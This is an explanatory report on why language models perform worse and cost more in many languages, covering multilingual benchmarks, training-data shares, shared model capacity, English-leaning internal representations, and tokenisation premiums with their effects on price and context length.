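Models tend to score lower in languages with less text, so they probably do worse in most untested languages than in tested ones, but only tests can show how much worse. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 64.3 percent in Giriama, far above chance, perhaps because knowledge of related languages such as Swahili helped. Models might do much worse in a language with no large relative. Chang and Bafna put the number of written languages at just over 3,800, so thousands of unwritten languages would need tests based on speech.

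### Evaluation as a remedy

Without a test, a developer cannot tell whether new training data has helped Oromo speakers. Tests are cheap compared with building a model. Xuan and colleagues estimate that MMLU-ProX cost about $80,000, including running the models, or less than $3,000 per translated language. Rating the translations took over 400 hours for 15 languages, or about 27 hours each. Native tests take more work because someone has to find or write the questions, but the INCLUDE-2.0 team found enough existing exams for 91 languages.

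Translated tests remain useful for comparing languages if speakers check the questions and researchers report culture-neutral ones separately, as *Global MMLU* recommends. Native tests are better for measuring local knowledge. Neither kind shows much about how well a model writes. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) found that most errors on two common types of multilingual test came from faulty reasoning or missing knowledge, and that the models reasoned in English. To find out whether a Hausa answer is clear and natural, a developer has to pay Hausa speakers to read it.

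Developers should also publish scores for each language when they release a model. Anthropic does this for 14 languages besides English. According to Caciolai and colleagues, OpenAI's document on GPT-5.4's safety and performance contained no multilingual results. A ministry choosing a model for a health service needs more than an average over many languages. It needs the score in each language its patients speak and a list of the languages that nobody has tested.

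Publishing scores may lead developers to train their models to do well on the test, so independent testers should keep some questions private and replace them regularly. A company with a poor score in Oromo might also stop listing the language as supported instead of improving the model. Oromo speakers would lose out if the company then blocked the language. If it only withdrew the claim of support, they would at least know not to rely on the model for medical advice.

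## Why models do worse in some languages: data, shared capacity and reliance on English

Models do worse in some languages than others even when the translations and grading are sound. Either those languages are inherently harder to learn from text, or developers build models in ways that suit English. Most of the evidence favours the second explanation, combined with a shortage of text in those languages.

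In the comprehension test by Moskvina and colleagues, native speakers did about equally well in all 12 languages, which suggests that no language is much harder than the others for its own speakers. Claude's scores in Yoruba also rose sharply within 18 months, though the language had not changed. A difficult grammar could still explain why models took longer to learn Yoruba, so researchers have examined features of languages one by one.

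### Whether some languages are harder to model

In *The Roots of Performance Disparity in Multilingual Language Models*, Shani, Reif and colleagues (2026) reviewed research on performance gaps between languages. They found that the gaps often shrink when researchers even out differences in how computers store each script, how tokenisers split words, and how much content models are trained on in each language.

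Researchers long suspected that word structure was the main reason models do worse in some languages. Turkish, for example, can express in one word what takes several in English, as in "evlerimizden", which means "from our houses". Turkish words therefore have many forms, and each form appears less often in a model's training data. Cotterell and colleagues (2018) compared 21 languages and found that models did worse in those with richer word structure. The difference largely disappeared when they replaced every word with its dictionary form, which seemed to confirm that some grammars are harder for models.

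Later studies attributed much of the gap to tokenisers. A standard tokeniser splits words by frequency, so it may split "evlerimizden" at points that don't match its meaningful parts, and split the same ending differently in another word. Park and colleagues (2021) narrowed the gap by splitting words at meaningful boundaries, as in ev-ler-imiz-den. Arnett and Bergen (2025) found that word structure predicted performance much less well once they accounted for differences in the amount of data.

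Computers store text as bytes, and some scripts need more bytes than others. Under the usual standard, a letter of the English alphabet takes one byte, an Arabic letter two and a Chinese character three. Many Hindi vowels are also stored as separate characters of three bytes each, so the name "Hindi" takes 5 bytes in English and 18 in Hindi (हिन्दी). A developer who gives every language the same number of bytes therefore gives Hindi less content than English. Chinese partly makes up for its higher byte count because each character carries more meaning than a letter.

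A model can also reuse less of what it knows when a language has a different script. Researchers have improved results in some low-resource languages by rewriting them in a script the model handles well. Since this doesn't change the grammar or vocabulary, part of the difficulty must have come from the script. Inconsistent spelling adds to the problem. For example, people often write South Asian languages in both the local script and Latin letters, and a model has to learn that both forms mean the same thing.

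There is less evidence on word order, and it is more mixed. Whether a language puts the verb in the middle or at the end does not reliably predict how well a model learns it. Languages with flexible word order often use endings to mark who did what to whom, and a model can lose that information if the tokeniser splits the endings. Similarity in word order helps predict how much of what a model learns in one language can carry over to another. An unusual word order may therefore be a disadvantage mainly because most of the training text is in languages that order words differently.

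Much of this research measures how well models predict text. Shani and colleagues warn that predicting text well does not guarantee good answers, especially in low-resource languages. They also acknowledge that the standard tests may underrepresent the languages with the least data.

Their contrast between difficult languages and design choices leaves out a third possibility, scarcity of text, which could make Yoruba hard to serve even if its grammar is not difficult. In an experiment, researchers can give every language the same small amount of text. A company building a leading model could do that only by throwing away most of its English text or by finding more Yoruba text, which may not exist.

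### How much of the training text each language gets

English has nearly half of the world's web addresses. The World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* reported in August 2026 that languages spoken mainly in low- and middle-income countries are underrepresented online, even when they have hundreds of millions of speakers. A language's share of the training data also depends on which web text developers keep and how often they use it.

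The table compares each language's share of speakers and web pages with its share of two sets of training text, all in percentages. One set was used to train Llama 2, an open-weight model that Meta released in 2023. The other is a research mixture that uses UniMax, the method for spreading training text more evenly across languages.

| Language | World's speakers | Pages in Common Crawl | Llama 2's training text | UniMax mixture |
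|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 19 | 42.1 | 89.70 | 5.00 |
| Chinese | 14.3 | 5.6 | 0.13 | 1.42 |
| Arabic | 4.1 | 0.7 | not available | 1.42 |

English has roughly 13 times as many web pages per speaker as Arabic. Llama 2's training text was far more lopsided than the web. Chinese made up about one in 18 pages in Common Crawl but only about one in 770 of Llama 2's training tokens. The difference between pages and tokens cannot explain a gap this large, so Meta must have left out most of the available Chinese text. In Llama 3, Meta's next generation, still only 8 percent of the training tokens were in languages other than English.

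Filtering can also change each language's share of the training data. Developers usually remove duplicates, spam and pages whose language they cannot identify. A filter trained on English examples of good writing might discard good pages in Hausa. Outsiders cannot easily check how often this happens, because developers rarely describe their filters in enough detail when they release a model.

The UniMax mixture comes from *ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025), a large study of multilingual training. The study used MADLAD-400, a web collection covering more than 400 languages, in which Hindi has less than 0.3 percent as much text as English. UniMax raised Hindi to more than a quarter of the English amount, partly by repeating Hindi text. But it also limits repetition, so languages with very little text still got very little. In a training run of 1 trillion tokens, Yoruba's share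 of 0.06 percent comes to 600 million tokens, and Wolof's smaller share comes to about 11 million.

Repeated text is worth less each time. Longpre and colleagues estimate how much new text it is equivalent to:

effective text = U × [1 + (1 − e^(−λ(D/U − 1))) ÷ λ]

U is the number of different tokens available, D is the number the model sees including repeats, and λ (lambda) sets how quickly repetition loses its value. The formula applies once a model has seen all the text at least once. The result never exceeds U × (1 + 1/λ), however large D becomes, so a developer cannot make up for missing text by repeating the available text. Their models trained on Hindi and Swahili showed these diminishing returns.

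Companies are therefore responsible for part of the imbalance, since Meta used little Chinese text even though the web had much more. They have much less control over the shortage of Wolof text. The argument that developers owe speakers a remedy for their choices is stronger for large languages with plenty of unused text than for languages with almost none.

### Why languages compete within one model

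A multilingual model uses the same parameters for all its languages. Adjusting those parameters to predict Finnish better may make its predictions in Thai worse. A larger model has more parameters, so it can represent the two languages more separately. Related languages interfere less and can help each other, because much of what a model learns from Swedish also applies to Norwegian.

In their 2020 paper on XLM-R, an early multilingual model, Conneau and colleagues called the drop in performance from adding languages the "curse of multilinguality". Tyler Chang and colleagues (2024) studied it across 250 languages, using models with at most 45 million parameters, tiny by current standards. Adding related languages improved results in low-resource languages but could lower them in high-resource ones.

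Longpre and colleagues tested much larger models. They ran 774 training experiments on models with 10 million to 8 billion parameters, and some of these varied the number of languages from 4 to 50. They summarised the effect in a formula:

L = L∞ + A × K^φ ÷ N^α + B × K^ψ ÷ D^β

- **L** is the model's loss in a language, which is lower when it predicts text better.
- **L∞** is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data, because nobody can predict text perfectly.
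- **K** is the number of languages, **N** the number of parameters and **D** the number of training tokens in each language.
- **A**, **B**, **α** and **β** are constants that the researchers fitted to their results.
- **φ** (phi) shows how adding languages strains the model's capacity. They estimated it at 0.11.
- **ψ** (psi) shows how adding languages changes the need for data in each one. They estimated it at −0.04, and the minus sign means that the languages help each other.

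If a developer doubles the number of languages and keeps N and D the same, the capacity term grows by about 8 percent (2^0.11 = 1.08) and the data term shrinks by about 3 percent (2^−0.04 = 0.97). According to Longpre and Ebrahimi's (2026) later summary of the study, keeping the loss from rising with the least compute requires a model 1.18 times as large and 1.66 times as much total text. Each language then needs 83 percent as much text as before.

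The computing needed for training is roughly proportional to model size times total text, so doubling the number of languages multiplies it by 1.18 × 1.66, or about 1.96. Four times as many languages would need about 3.8 times as much computing, so the computing per language stays nearly constant. Shared capacity therefore adds expense for a developer who can afford a larger model, but it does not set a fixed limit on how many languages the model can learn.

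The formula assumes equal amounts of text in each language and ignores repetition, neither of which is realistic for Wolof. It also predicts loss rather than correct answers, and its basis is too narrow to rely on for a model with a thousand languages.

Models also needed more computing to reach the same quality when they used a multilingual vocabulary or trained on multilingual text, and the effect was largest for English. A company with mostly English-speaking customers therefore has a commercial reason to keep other languages' shares of the training data small.

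How well a model learns a language also depends on which other languages it is trained on. Longpre and colleagues compared models trained on one language with models trained on an equal mix of two. The second language usually slowed learning of the first, but less when the two shared a script. On a scale where 0 means no effect and negative scores mean slower learning, pairs with the same script averaged −0.23 and pairs with different scripts averaged −0.39. English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of 30 languages, while Urdu and Pashto did badly with every partner. The researchers measured about 80 pairs directly and estimated the rest. These scores are for models with 2 billion parameters, and larger models scored better.

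An earlier study, *Scaling Laws for Multilingual Language Models*, proposed that a language family's loss depends only on its own share of the training text, and tested this with more than 100 models and 23 languages. Longpre and colleagues found that a formula with separate terms for particular partner languages better predicted results for new mixtures, explaining 82 percent of the variation, compared with 70 percent for the earlier formula. A developer who wants to improve a model's Norwegian should therefore consider how much Swedish is in the mixture, as well as how much Norwegian.

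### Whether models work in English internally

A model processes text through a stack of layers. The largest version of Llama 2 has 80, and each one revises a list of 8,192 numbers for every token. After the last layer, the model converts the list for the final token into a probability for each possible next token. In a method called the logit lens, researchers apply this last step early, say after layer 50, to see which word the model would produce if it stopped there.

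In *Do Llamas Work in English?* (2024), Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues decoded the intermediate layers of Llama 2 into words. One prompt listed French words with their Chinese translations and ended with "fleur", for the model to translate. The final layer gave the right answer, 花, but the middle layers gave "flower", even though the prompt contained no English. When the largest Llama 2 model translated into Chinese, no language stood out in the first 40 layers. English led from layer 41 to layer 70, and Chinese led in the last ten.

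Wendler and colleagues suggest that the model works with concepts that lie closer to English words than to words in other languages, since nearly 90 percent of its training text was English. They reject the view that it translates everything into English, processes it in English and translates the result back, because the logit lens cannot detect most of the information in the middle layers, which has no direct bearing on the next word.

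Tokenisers may contribute to the English bias. When the model only had to repeat a Chinese word, the probability of that word rose as early in the middle layers as the probability of its English equivalent. For the other languages, the probability of the English word rose first. All the Chinese test words were single tokens, compared with 55 percent of the French words and 13 percent of the Russian ones.

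Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, intervened in a model's computation, whereas the logit lens only observes it. They found sentences that a model translated well in one direction and badly in another. They copied the model's internal state from the good run into the bad one, one layer at a time, and checked what changed. As a control, they copied in the state from a different sentence.

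In Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers, copying in a state at around layer 16 from a run that translated into English switched the output to English. The control worked just as well, so the state carried a language at that point but not yet the content of the sentence. Content appeared at layer 17. On a reading test, copying the state from the same question raised accuracy from 22 percent at layer 16 to 71 percent at layer 17, while a state from another question left it near chance. The model did not settle on a particular language other than English until around layer 24. The researchers found the same order in two other open-weight models.

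English appeared much earlier than other target languages, which supports the idea that these models start from English by default. A switch to English alone would be expected, because the copied states came from translations into English.

However, the language a model appears to use internally depends on how researchers measure it. In *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026) compared several methods on the same middle layers. They found the most English with the logit lens. They found much less English, and more of the prompt's language, when they compared the model's internal states with those typical of each language. The tuned lens, which corrects for differences between layers, also showed less English than the logit lens. But Wendler and colleagues had avoided the tuned lens because it learns to predict the model's final output, which could hide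 an intermediate step in English.

Researchers have no direct record of a model's internal language, so they cannot check which method is right. Comparing models with a single method is less sensitive to this problem. When Bayazit and colleagues did this with three models translating between languages other than English, signs of English were strongest in Llama 2, weaker in Aya-23 and weakest in Apertus, the most multilingual of the three. Reliance on English therefore seems to vary with how developers train a model. The study covered only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and did not include very low-resource languages.

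Internal similarity between languages can also be an advantage. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) tracked how the correct answers to maths problems emerged across layers and found much the same progression in every language. A shared internal space would help explain cross-lingual transfer. The risk of relying on English is greater for ideas that English does not express neatly, such as the Hungarian distinction between older and younger brothers. Wendler and colleagues left open whether the English bias affects models' answers in such cases.

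### What predicts a model's score in a language

*DEPART* (Uppadhyay and colleagues, 2026) examined data, tokenisers and similarity to English together. It tested seven open-weight models, with 3.5 to 122 billion parameters, on nine tests of understanding in 63 languages and six tests of reasoning in 62. Languages that were hard for one model were mostly hard for the others. Agreement between the models' language rankings ranged from 0.31 to 0.91 depending on the test, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings).

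Average scores rose steadily with resource class, from 42 percent in class 1 to 70 percent in class 5. The class 5 figure may be for English alone, because the researchers describe English as the only class 5 language in their data, although Joshi and colleagues put seven languages in that class.

Their analysis starts from a simple equation:

score = μ + τ + α + u + ε

μ (mu) is the overall average, τ (tau) the effect of the test, α (alpha) the effect of the language, u the effect of the model, and ε (epsilon) the variation left over. If a test is easy across models and languages, τ is high, and if every model does badly in Yoruba, Yoruba's α is low. The typical size of α was 7.8 points for understanding and 8.8 for reasoning, so scores in a language typically differed by about 8 to 9 points from what the model and test alone would predict.

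The researchers then added features of each language: its resource class, script and family, and its distance from English in grammar, sounds and geography. The typical size of α fell to 3.5 points for understanding and 2.1 for reasoning. They calculated the share of the variance that the features explain as follows:

share explained = 1 − (remaining size of α)² ÷ (original size of α)²

This gives about 80 percent for understanding and 94 percent for reasoning. The published figures are slightly lower, at 79 and 92 percent, because they average over a wide range of plausible values, from 57 to 93 percent for understanding and from 73 to 99 percent for reasoning. Squaring also makes the result look more complete than it is, since 3.5 points is still almost half of the original 7.8.

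The full equation adds features that depend on both the model and the language, along with effects for particular combinations:

score = β₀ + τ + x·β + u + s + r × fertility + v + w + α + ε

The table explains each term. The percentages are shares of the variation that remains after the first three terms.

| Term | Meaning | Understanding | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| β₀ | Starting level, similar to μ | | |
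| τ | How easy the test is | | |
| x·β | All measured features, each multiplied by its estimated effect | | |
| u | How good the model is overall | 66.7% | 12.7% |
| s | How well a model suits a particular test | 13.6% | 46.3% |
| r × fertility | How much a model is affected when its tokeniser uses more tokens per word | 1.4% | 12.1% |
| v | How well a model handles a particular language | 6.9% | 9.4% |
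| w | How hard a test is in a particular language | 3.6% | 4.3% |
| α | Anything else about the language | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| ε | Remaining noise | 6.3% | 13.8% |

The small shares for α understate the effect of language because the measured features already account for most of it. For reasoning, s has the largest share, so a model that does well on one reasoning test may do badly on another.

The v term is 4 to 5 points for a typical model-language pair. Uppadhyay and colleagues plausibly attribute it to undisclosed decisions about training data, but they could not check this.

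The strongest predictor was how similar a model's internal state for a language is to its state for English. The researchers gave each model the same sentences in English and in other languages and compared the states in its middle layer. An increase of one standard deviation in similarity was associated with 6.5 more points on understanding and 9.4 more on reasoning. No other numerical feature had a clearly positive effect on both. Resource class had an effect of 3.7 points on reasoning, but its effect on understanding could not be distinguished from zero. The 79 and 92 percent figures exclude similarity, which the researchers added only in the full equation.

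These are correlations, so they don't show that increasing similarity would improve performance. If a developer added a large amount of good Yoruba text, the model would probably answer better in Yoruba, and its internal states for Yoruba sentences would probably also come to resemble those for their English translations. Similarity would then be a sign that the model had learned Yoruba, and increasing it by other means might achieve nothing. The study's figures are consistent with this. Adding similarity to the equation reduced the estimated effect of resource class from 3.8 to 2.2 points on understanding and from 5.7 to 3.7 on reasoning, so the two partly measure the same thing.

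The 79 and 92 percent figures also do not establish whether the languages or the developers are responsible. Script and language family are properties of a language, but they also correlate with wealth, the amount of text online and how well tokenisers work. Many of the tests are translations, so if translators did worse work in some languages, their mistakes would appear in the equation as an effect of the language.

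Controlled training could separate these explanations. A developer could train two models on the same text, adding a step for one that makes its internal states for different languages more similar. If that model answered better in Yoruba, similarity would be a cause worth working on. Otherwise, the money would be better spent on Yoruba text.

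## What tokenisation costs speakers of different languages

A model can answer as well in Marathi as in English and still be more expensive to use in Marathi. Companies that build products on a model usually pay its provider by the token, and the same message usually takes more tokens in Marathi. Marathi speakers who use a free chatbot pay nothing, but they reach the usage limit sooner if the service sets it in tokens.

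### How a tokeniser learns to cut text

The usual method, byte-pair encoding, builds a vocabulary of tokens from sample text:

1. Split the sample into bytes. There are 256 possible bytes, so the vocabulary starts with 256 tokens.
2. Count every pair of neighbouring tokens and find the most frequent pair. In English text this might be "t" followed by "h".
3. Add that pair to the vocabulary as a new token, "th", and join the two wherever they occur together.
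4. Repeat until the vocabulary is full. "Th" and "e" soon become "the", and later rounds produce longer words such as "market".

The tokeniser then applies the same merges in the same order to whatever a user writes. Pairs that were rare in the sample never merged, so words containing them stay in small pieces.

Suppose a tokeniser is built from a sample with 900 million words of English and 1 million of Marathi. An English word that makes up 1 in 100,000 English words appears 9,000 times. A Marathi word that is a hundred times as common in its own language appears only 1,000 times, so the English word gets its own token first. *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages* (Petrov, La Malfa and colleagues, 2023) gives an extreme case. GPT-2's tokeniser had a single token for "rawdownloadcloneembedreportprint" but split защо, the four-letter Bulgarian word for "why", into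 six tokens.

The script also affects how many tokens a text needs. A Marathi letter takes three bytes, so the tokeniser needs two merges to assemble one letter. In *Do All Languages Cost the Same?*, Ahia, Kumar and colleagues (2023) trained tokenisers on the same content in many scripts, so no language had more text than another. Some scripts still needed more tokens than others, even with a vocabulary of 50,000.

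The sentence "I am going to the market today" is "मी आज बाजारात जात आहे" in Marathi. The first line below has one token per word, and the second has one per character:

- I · am · going · to · the · market · today (7 tokens)
- म · ी · आ · ज · ब · ा · ज · ा · र · ा · त · ज · ा · त · आ · ह · े (17 tokens)

*The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam, 2026) reports that GPT-4's tokeniser averages about one character per token in Marathi's script, so it would need roughly 17 tokens for this sentence. GPT-4o's newer tokeniser needs only 6, but this is an easy sentence made of common words. Over 2,009 professionally translated sentences, GPT-4o's tokeniser used 82 percent more tokens for Marathi than for English.

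### The token premium and its effects

Petrov and colleagues defined the token premium on parallel sentences:

token premium = tokens in the language ÷ tokens in English for the same sentences

"Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages" (2023) compared the number of tokens needed for the same sentences, about 2,000 of them, in 200 languages. With the tokeniser that ChatGPT and GPT-4 used in 2023, Portuguese needed 1.48 times as many tokens as English, Arabic 3.04 times, Burmese 11.70 times and Shan, a language of Myanmar, 15.05 times.

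Suppose a language has a premium of 3 and the provider charges $10 per million tokens.

- **Price:** content that takes a million tokens in English takes 3 million and costs $30, as much as English would cost at $30 per million.
- **Context window:** this is the amount of text a model can work with at once. A window of one million tokens holds only a third as much content, the equivalent of about 333,000 tokens of English.
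- **Waiting time:** a model writes one token after another. At 100 tokens a second, an answer that takes 3 seconds in English takes 9.

Reading is less affected than writing. When Petrov and colleagues timed RoBERTa, an older model that reads text but does not write it, Shan took almost twice as long as English despite needing nearly 19 times as many tokens. *The Token Tax* (2025) probably greatly overestimates how much extra tokens add to the cost of training. It estimates that doubling the number of tokens would raise the cost of training Llama 3.1 405B from $105 million to $420 million, which assumes that all the computing grows with the square of a text's length. Only one component does, as Serval notes in *The Invisible Language Tax* (2026).

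A premium of 3 does not triple every bill, because some tokens may be in English whatever the user's language. A company may write its standing instructions to a chatbot in English, and models often reason in English before they answer. If an English speaker's request takes 2,700 tokens of reasoning and 300 tokens of answer, the total is 3,000. In a language with a premium of 3, the same answer takes 900 tokens, so the total is 3,600 if the model still reasons in English, or 20 percent more. If the model reasons in the user's language, the total is 9,000.

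Long conversations can widen the gap. Many applications resend the whole conversation at each turn, and Google doubles the price of input to Gemini 3.1 Pro once a request exceeds 200,000 tokens. Serval simulated a conversation that grew by the equivalent of 5,000 English tokens per turn, with French using 1.41 times as many tokens as English. The higher price applied from turn 29 in French and from turn 41 in English. From turn 29 to turn 40, the French user paid 2.8 times as much per turn as the English user.

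When Ahia and colleagues measured spending on ChatGPT in 2023, summarising news articles cost up to four times as much in Telugu and Amharic as in English. Most requests in those two languages also left no room in the model's 4,096-token window for a worked example, although adding one improved results in most other languages. Languages that needed more tokens tended to be spoken in countries with lower human development, so the highest costs often fell on the people least able to afford them.

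### Premiums in 2026

Context windows have grown greatly since then, and most tokenisation premiums have fallen. Serval counted tokens for the same news articles with the tokenisers of widely used models. For OpenAI, it used the tokeniser that the company introduced with GPT-4o and kept for the GPT-5 family.

| Language | OpenAI | Gemma 3 | Mistral | Llama 3 | DeepSeek | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
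| French | 1.36 | 1.41 | 1.31 | 1.58 | 1.55 | 1.56 |
| Chinese (simplified) | 1.26 | 1.09 | 1.40 | 1.31 | 0.95 | 1.03 |
| Arabic | 1.43 | 1.52 | 1.30 | 1.73 | 1.70 | 1.66 |
| Hindi | 1.61 | 1.34 | 1.84 | 2.63 | 2.90 | 4.56 |
| Wolof | 1.62 | 1.64 | 1.73 | 1.78 | 1.75 | 1.79 |
| Khmer | 3.24 | 2.43 | 14.32 | 8.50 | 6.46 | 6.27 |

Arabic's token premium over English has roughly halved since GPT-4, and the size of a language's premium now depends heavily on which model a user chooses. Hindi needs a third more tokens than English with Gemma 3's tokeniser and over four times as many as English with Qwen3's.

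The premium can mislead in comparisons between providers, because its baseline is each tokeniser's own English count. Claude's current tokeniser has an ordinary French premium of 1.45, but it splits text in every language into more tokens than the others do. For the English articles, Serval counted 84,000 tokens with Claude's tokeniser and 52,000 to 54,000 with the others. For the French articles, it counted 122,000 with Claude's and 71,000 with Mistral's. Anthropic had already warned in its announcement *Claude Opus 4.7* that an updated tokeniser could turn the same input into up to 1.35 times as many tokens. Buyers should therefore compare what each provider charges for a whole document in the relevant language.

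RWS, a company that sells translation and AI data services, reports on its study page, *Understand how today's LLMs perform across multiple tasks and languages*, that Gemini 2.5 Pro's tokeniser was up to 3.5 times as efficient as Claude Sonnet 4.5's on non-Latin scripts such as Tamil. The company's announcement, *AI's language gap is closing* (2026), presents this as a 3.5-fold difference in cost, which is true only if both providers charge the same per token. RWS has a commercial interest in its conclusion that businesses need continuous evaluation, though others can easily check the token counts. Both providers have since released successors to these models.

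Arimbur and colleagues estimated how tokenisation premiums would affect costs for an Indian business whose support chatbot handles 100,000 chats a month. With GPT-4o, the monthly bill would be about 57,000 rupees in English, 103,000 in Marathi and 284,000 in Odia. With Sarvam 105B, an Indian model, the Odia service would cost about 5,000 rupees. Price differences between models can thus be much larger than the premium, and a business that can switch models may avoid most of the cost. Arimbur and colleagues did not check whether the cheaper model's answers were as good.

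### Performance and cost in the languages of the European Union

Anyone who writes to the EU's institutions in one of its treaty languages is entitled to an answer in the same language. *Language Equality has a Price* (Hakimov, Osswald and colleagues, 2026) examined how well models could hold conversations in the EU's 24 official languages and six others, and what this cost.

Nine models played 14 dialogue games against or alongside copies of themselves. In one game, a player describes a word without using certain related words, and in another, two players negotiate how to divide some items. A program checks whether the players follow the rules and reach the goal. The score, from 0 to 100, combines the share of games a model completes with how well it plays them. Each model played about 400 games per language.

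The table gives the scores and the cost in dollars of running all the games in a language. GLM-5.2 was the best open-weight model.

| Language | GPT-5.4 score | GPT-5.4 cost | Opus 4.8 score | Opus 4.8 cost | GLM-5.2 score | GLM-5.2 cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 91.8 | 24.7 | 84.4 | 30.6 | 65.6 | 5.2 |
| Spanish | 85.2 | 33.2 | 70.0 | 38.7 | 62.0 | 4.4 |
| Finnish | 93.6 | 30.2 | 79.6 | 41.4 | 61.1 | 8.4 |
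| Latvian | 91.8 | 32.1 | 79.9 | 40.1 | 61.9 | 10.2 |
| Lithuanian | 77.9 | 53.6 | 74.1 | 85.3 | 59.5 | 14.2 |
| Maltese | 92.0 | 33.1 | 75.6 | 44.2 | 45.4 | 11.8 |
| Irish | 84.9 | 53.8 | 76.3 | 82.5 | 40.5 | 17.4 |

Across all models, the median language other than English cost 31 percent more than English and scored 10 percent lower. GPT-5.4 played as well in Maltese as in English, although Maltese has less than 2 billion words of crawled web text and English has about 35 trillion. The Maltese games still cost a third more. Both commercial models beat every open-weight model in all 24 EU languages, so the cheaper models also performed worst in small languages.

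Tokenisers explain only part of the extra cost. Hakimov and colleagues count about twice as many tokens per word in Finnish, Estonian and Maltese as in English, and conclude that speakers of these languages pay roughly twice as much. But with GPT-5.4, the games cost only 22 to 34 percent more in these languages. Counting tokens per word overstates the extra cost for a language like Finnish, where one word often translates to several in English.

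Tokenisation also cannot explain why games in Lithuanian cost 67 percent more than games in Latvian with GPT-5.4, since the two languages need similar numbers of tokens per word. Perhaps the Lithuanian games went on longer, or the translated instructions were confusing. Models translated the games, and native speakers checked the translations in only six languages, which did not include Lithuanian or Irish. Each model played only once in each language, so small differences may be due to chance.

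### Sending easy questions to a small model

Businesses can reduce their costs by sending each question to a small model first and passing it to a larger one only when the small model's confidence is low. This could disadvantage speakers of some languages, because cheaper models tend to have larger performance gaps between languages and a model may assign high confidence to a wrong answer.

In *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?*, Hossen, Rahman and colleagues (2026) tested the method in English, Bangla, Hindi and Urdu with three pairs of open-weight models. The small models had 1 to 1.7 billion parameters and the large ones 3 to 4 billion. They measured confidence by how much more probability the small model gave its first choice of answer than its second. They then sent the half of the questions with the lowest confidence, across all four languages, to the large model.

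On average, English speakers lost the most. The large model received 44 percent of English questions and 51 to 53 percent of those in the other three languages, presumably because the small models were more confident in English. This lowered accuracy in English by 1.35 points and raised it in the others by 0.3 to 0.6 points, compared with sending the large model half of the questions in each language. English still had the highest accuracy. The large model received the smallest share of questions from English in five of the nine combinations of task and model family, from Bangla in three and from Urdu in one. In the most uneven combination, the shares of two languages differed by 30 points.

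Equal quotas for each language remove that difference, and in seven of the nine combinations they had no clear effect on overall accuracy. They don't solve the problem of confident mistakes. On a hard knowledge exam, the small models got 63 to 86 percent of their most confident answers wrong, and choosing questions by confidence was hardly better than choosing them at random. These models are all far smaller than commercial ones, so a large provider's results could be quite different.

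### Larger and better-balanced vocabularies

A larger vocabulary leaves room for more words from more languages. OpenAI doubled its vocabulary with GPT-4o, and Arimbur and colleagues measured the effect on the languages of India:

| Language | GPT-4 (100,277 tokens) | GPT-4o (200,019 tokens) | Sarvam-30B (262,144 tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 4.78 | 1.57 | 1.31 |
| Malayalam | 8.94 | 1.95 | 1.62 |
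| Odia | 12.48 | 5.01 | 1.43 |
| Santali | 12.76 | 13.72 | 1.81 |
| Mizo | 1.96 | 1.81 | 1.78 |

Hindi and Malayalam gained a great deal, while Santali, which has its own script, became slightly worse off. Extra vocabulary space helps a language only if the developer allocates some of it to that language. Sarvam's results show that the high tokenisation premiums for Odia and Santali are avoidable.

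A larger vocabulary makes the model bigger, because each token needs its own list of numbers. With 8,192 numbers per token, as in the largest Llama 2, another 100,000 tokens add about 0.8 billion parameters, or twice that if the model keeps separate lists for input and output. That is a small increase for a frontier model but a large one for a model meant to run on a phone.

Developers can also divide a vocabulary of the same size more evenly among languages. Petrov and colleagues suggest building a separate tokeniser for each language, then filling a shared vocabulary by repeatedly adding the most useful token for whichever language has the highest premium. English would lose little, because the last tokens in a large vocabulary are rare words. With a third of GPT-4's vocabulary, English text would need only 10 percent more tokens.

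In Serval's experiment with French and English, raising the French share of the tokeniser's sample text from zero to 25 percent reduced the French premium from about 1.8 to 1.17. Going from 25 to 75 percent reduced the number of French tokens by only another 2.3 percent and increased the number of English tokens by 3.8 percent. With hundreds of languages, competition for space in the tokeniser's vocabulary would be much tougher.

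*A Multi-Word Tokenizer for 204 Languages That Needs Fewer Tokens Than GPT-4o's* (2026) describes a tokeniser that has the same vocabulary size as GPT-4o's but uses fewer tokens in English and in 161 of 204 languages, partly because some of its tokens span several words. Its developers have not yet trained a model with it, so its effect on answer quality is unknown. Fewer tokens do not necessarily lead to better answers, and Uppadhyay and colleagues found that extra tokens affect some models much more than others.

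Changing the tokeniser of an existing model is difficult because the model has learned to work with the old tokens. When Serval added 24,269 French tokens to Qwen3's tokeniser, the premium fell only from 1.56 to 1.43. A thorough change usually has to wait for a new model. OpenAI has adopted a larger vocabulary, and Google's tokeniser for Gemma 3 and Gemini 2.0 has relatively low premiums for Hindi and Khmer. However, no large provider's tokeniser in these comparisons has nearly equal premiums across languages.

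### Models without a tokeniser

A model can also read bytes or characters directly, so languages don't compete for space in a vocabulary. Counts by Petrov and colleagues show that this reduces the disparity between languages, although *The Tokenizer Tax Across 25 European Languages* (2026) says it eliminates it. Shan's premium was 3.94 instead of 15 for ByT5, which reads bytes. A premium remained because Shan's script uses three bytes for every character. Shani and colleagues point to newer encodings, such as MYTE, that lessen the byte penalty.

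The improvement from byte-level models comes with longer sequences in every language. An English token typically holds about four characters, so a byte-level model processes roughly four times as many units for the same English text. Google researchers built ByT5, a byte-level model, but none of the widely used models that Serval examined in 2026 works this way.

### Charging by content

Providers could keep the tokeniser and change how they charge, for example by billing per character. Petrov and colleagues object that Burmese needs about four times as many characters as Cantonese for the same content. However, Shan, which needs the most characters relative to English of the languages they report, needs 1.42 times as many, so billing per character would remove nearly all of the surcharge that speakers of such languages pay. Chinese would cost about a third as much as English.

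A provider could also count tokens for billing with a second, fairer tokeniser, or divide each bill by the language's premium. Petrov and colleagues point out that separate billing would not speed up answers or fit more text into the context window, and the same is true of dividing the bill. The provider would still have to process the extra tokens, so it would either earn less profit or charge other customers more. If 5 percent of the content were in languages with a premium of 3 and the rest were in English, the provider would process 10 percent more tokens than if all of it were in English. A uniform price for the same content would then be 10 percent above the current English price, and speakers of those languages would pay about a third of what they pay now.

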